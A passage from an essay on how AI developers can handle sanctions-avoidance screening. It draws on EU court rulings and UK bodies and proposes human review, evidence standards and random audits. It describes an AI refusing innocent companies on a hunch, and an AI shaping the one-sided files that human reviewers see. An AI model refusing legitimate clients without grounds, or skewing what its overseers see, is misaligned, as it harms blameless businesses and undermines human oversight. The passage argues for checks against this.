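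Sharing decisions also reduces the work. Lithuania, France and Latvia publish lists of companies that their authorities judge to be owned or controlled by sanctioned people, according to Global Sanctions' *European Court of Justice judgment on national lists of entities* (2026). Each bank can look up the answer, and the company has one decision to challenge.

### Innocent affiliates and the AI's discretion

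Bans that apply to a widely defined group will cover companies that did nothing wrong. British firms can break sanctions law without knowing it, and HM Treasury suspects that this leads them to drop legitimate clients whose ownership is unclear. The European Commission warns that a long asset freeze can bankrupt a company that isn't itself on the sanctions list. The main reply to this objection is that companies have the right to disprove control, but doing so can take years. The Court of Justice ruled on EM System more than five years after the banks froze its accounts, and it left the final decision to the Lithuanian courts.

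An AI developer should therefore give Elm the reasons for a refusal at once, set a deadline for its own review, and keep offering services that Alder could do little harm with. Those measures would reduce the harm from mistaken refusals, though some innocent companies would still lose business while they waited for the review.

The remaining worry is that an AI with the power to decide what counts as avoidance can cut companies off on a hunch, since a plausible story about hidden influence is easy to write. Lithuania's authorities told such a story about Inter Rao Lietuva, an electricity importer indirectly owned by a Russian energy company, when they argued that Russia's president can control any business operating in Russia. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-147/25* (2026) rejects that argument as too general. Informal control can count, but the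 authorities must prove it with direct evidence or with a "sufficiently specific, precise and consistent" set of signs.

A developer can hold its AI to the same standard by requiring it to cite a document for every sign of avoidance, and by letting it flag possible avoidance but never decide whether avoidance occurred. The people who decide should have some independence from the developer. Britain's panel is only a partial model because, as *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel* explains, HMRC's commissioners appoint its members.

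Even with a good panel, the AI keeps some discretion because it chooses which cases and facts the humans see. Reviewers who receive a one-sided file about Dogwood will probably agree with it. The developer should therefore also have people investigate a random sample of the companies the AI cleared or refused without asking anyone.
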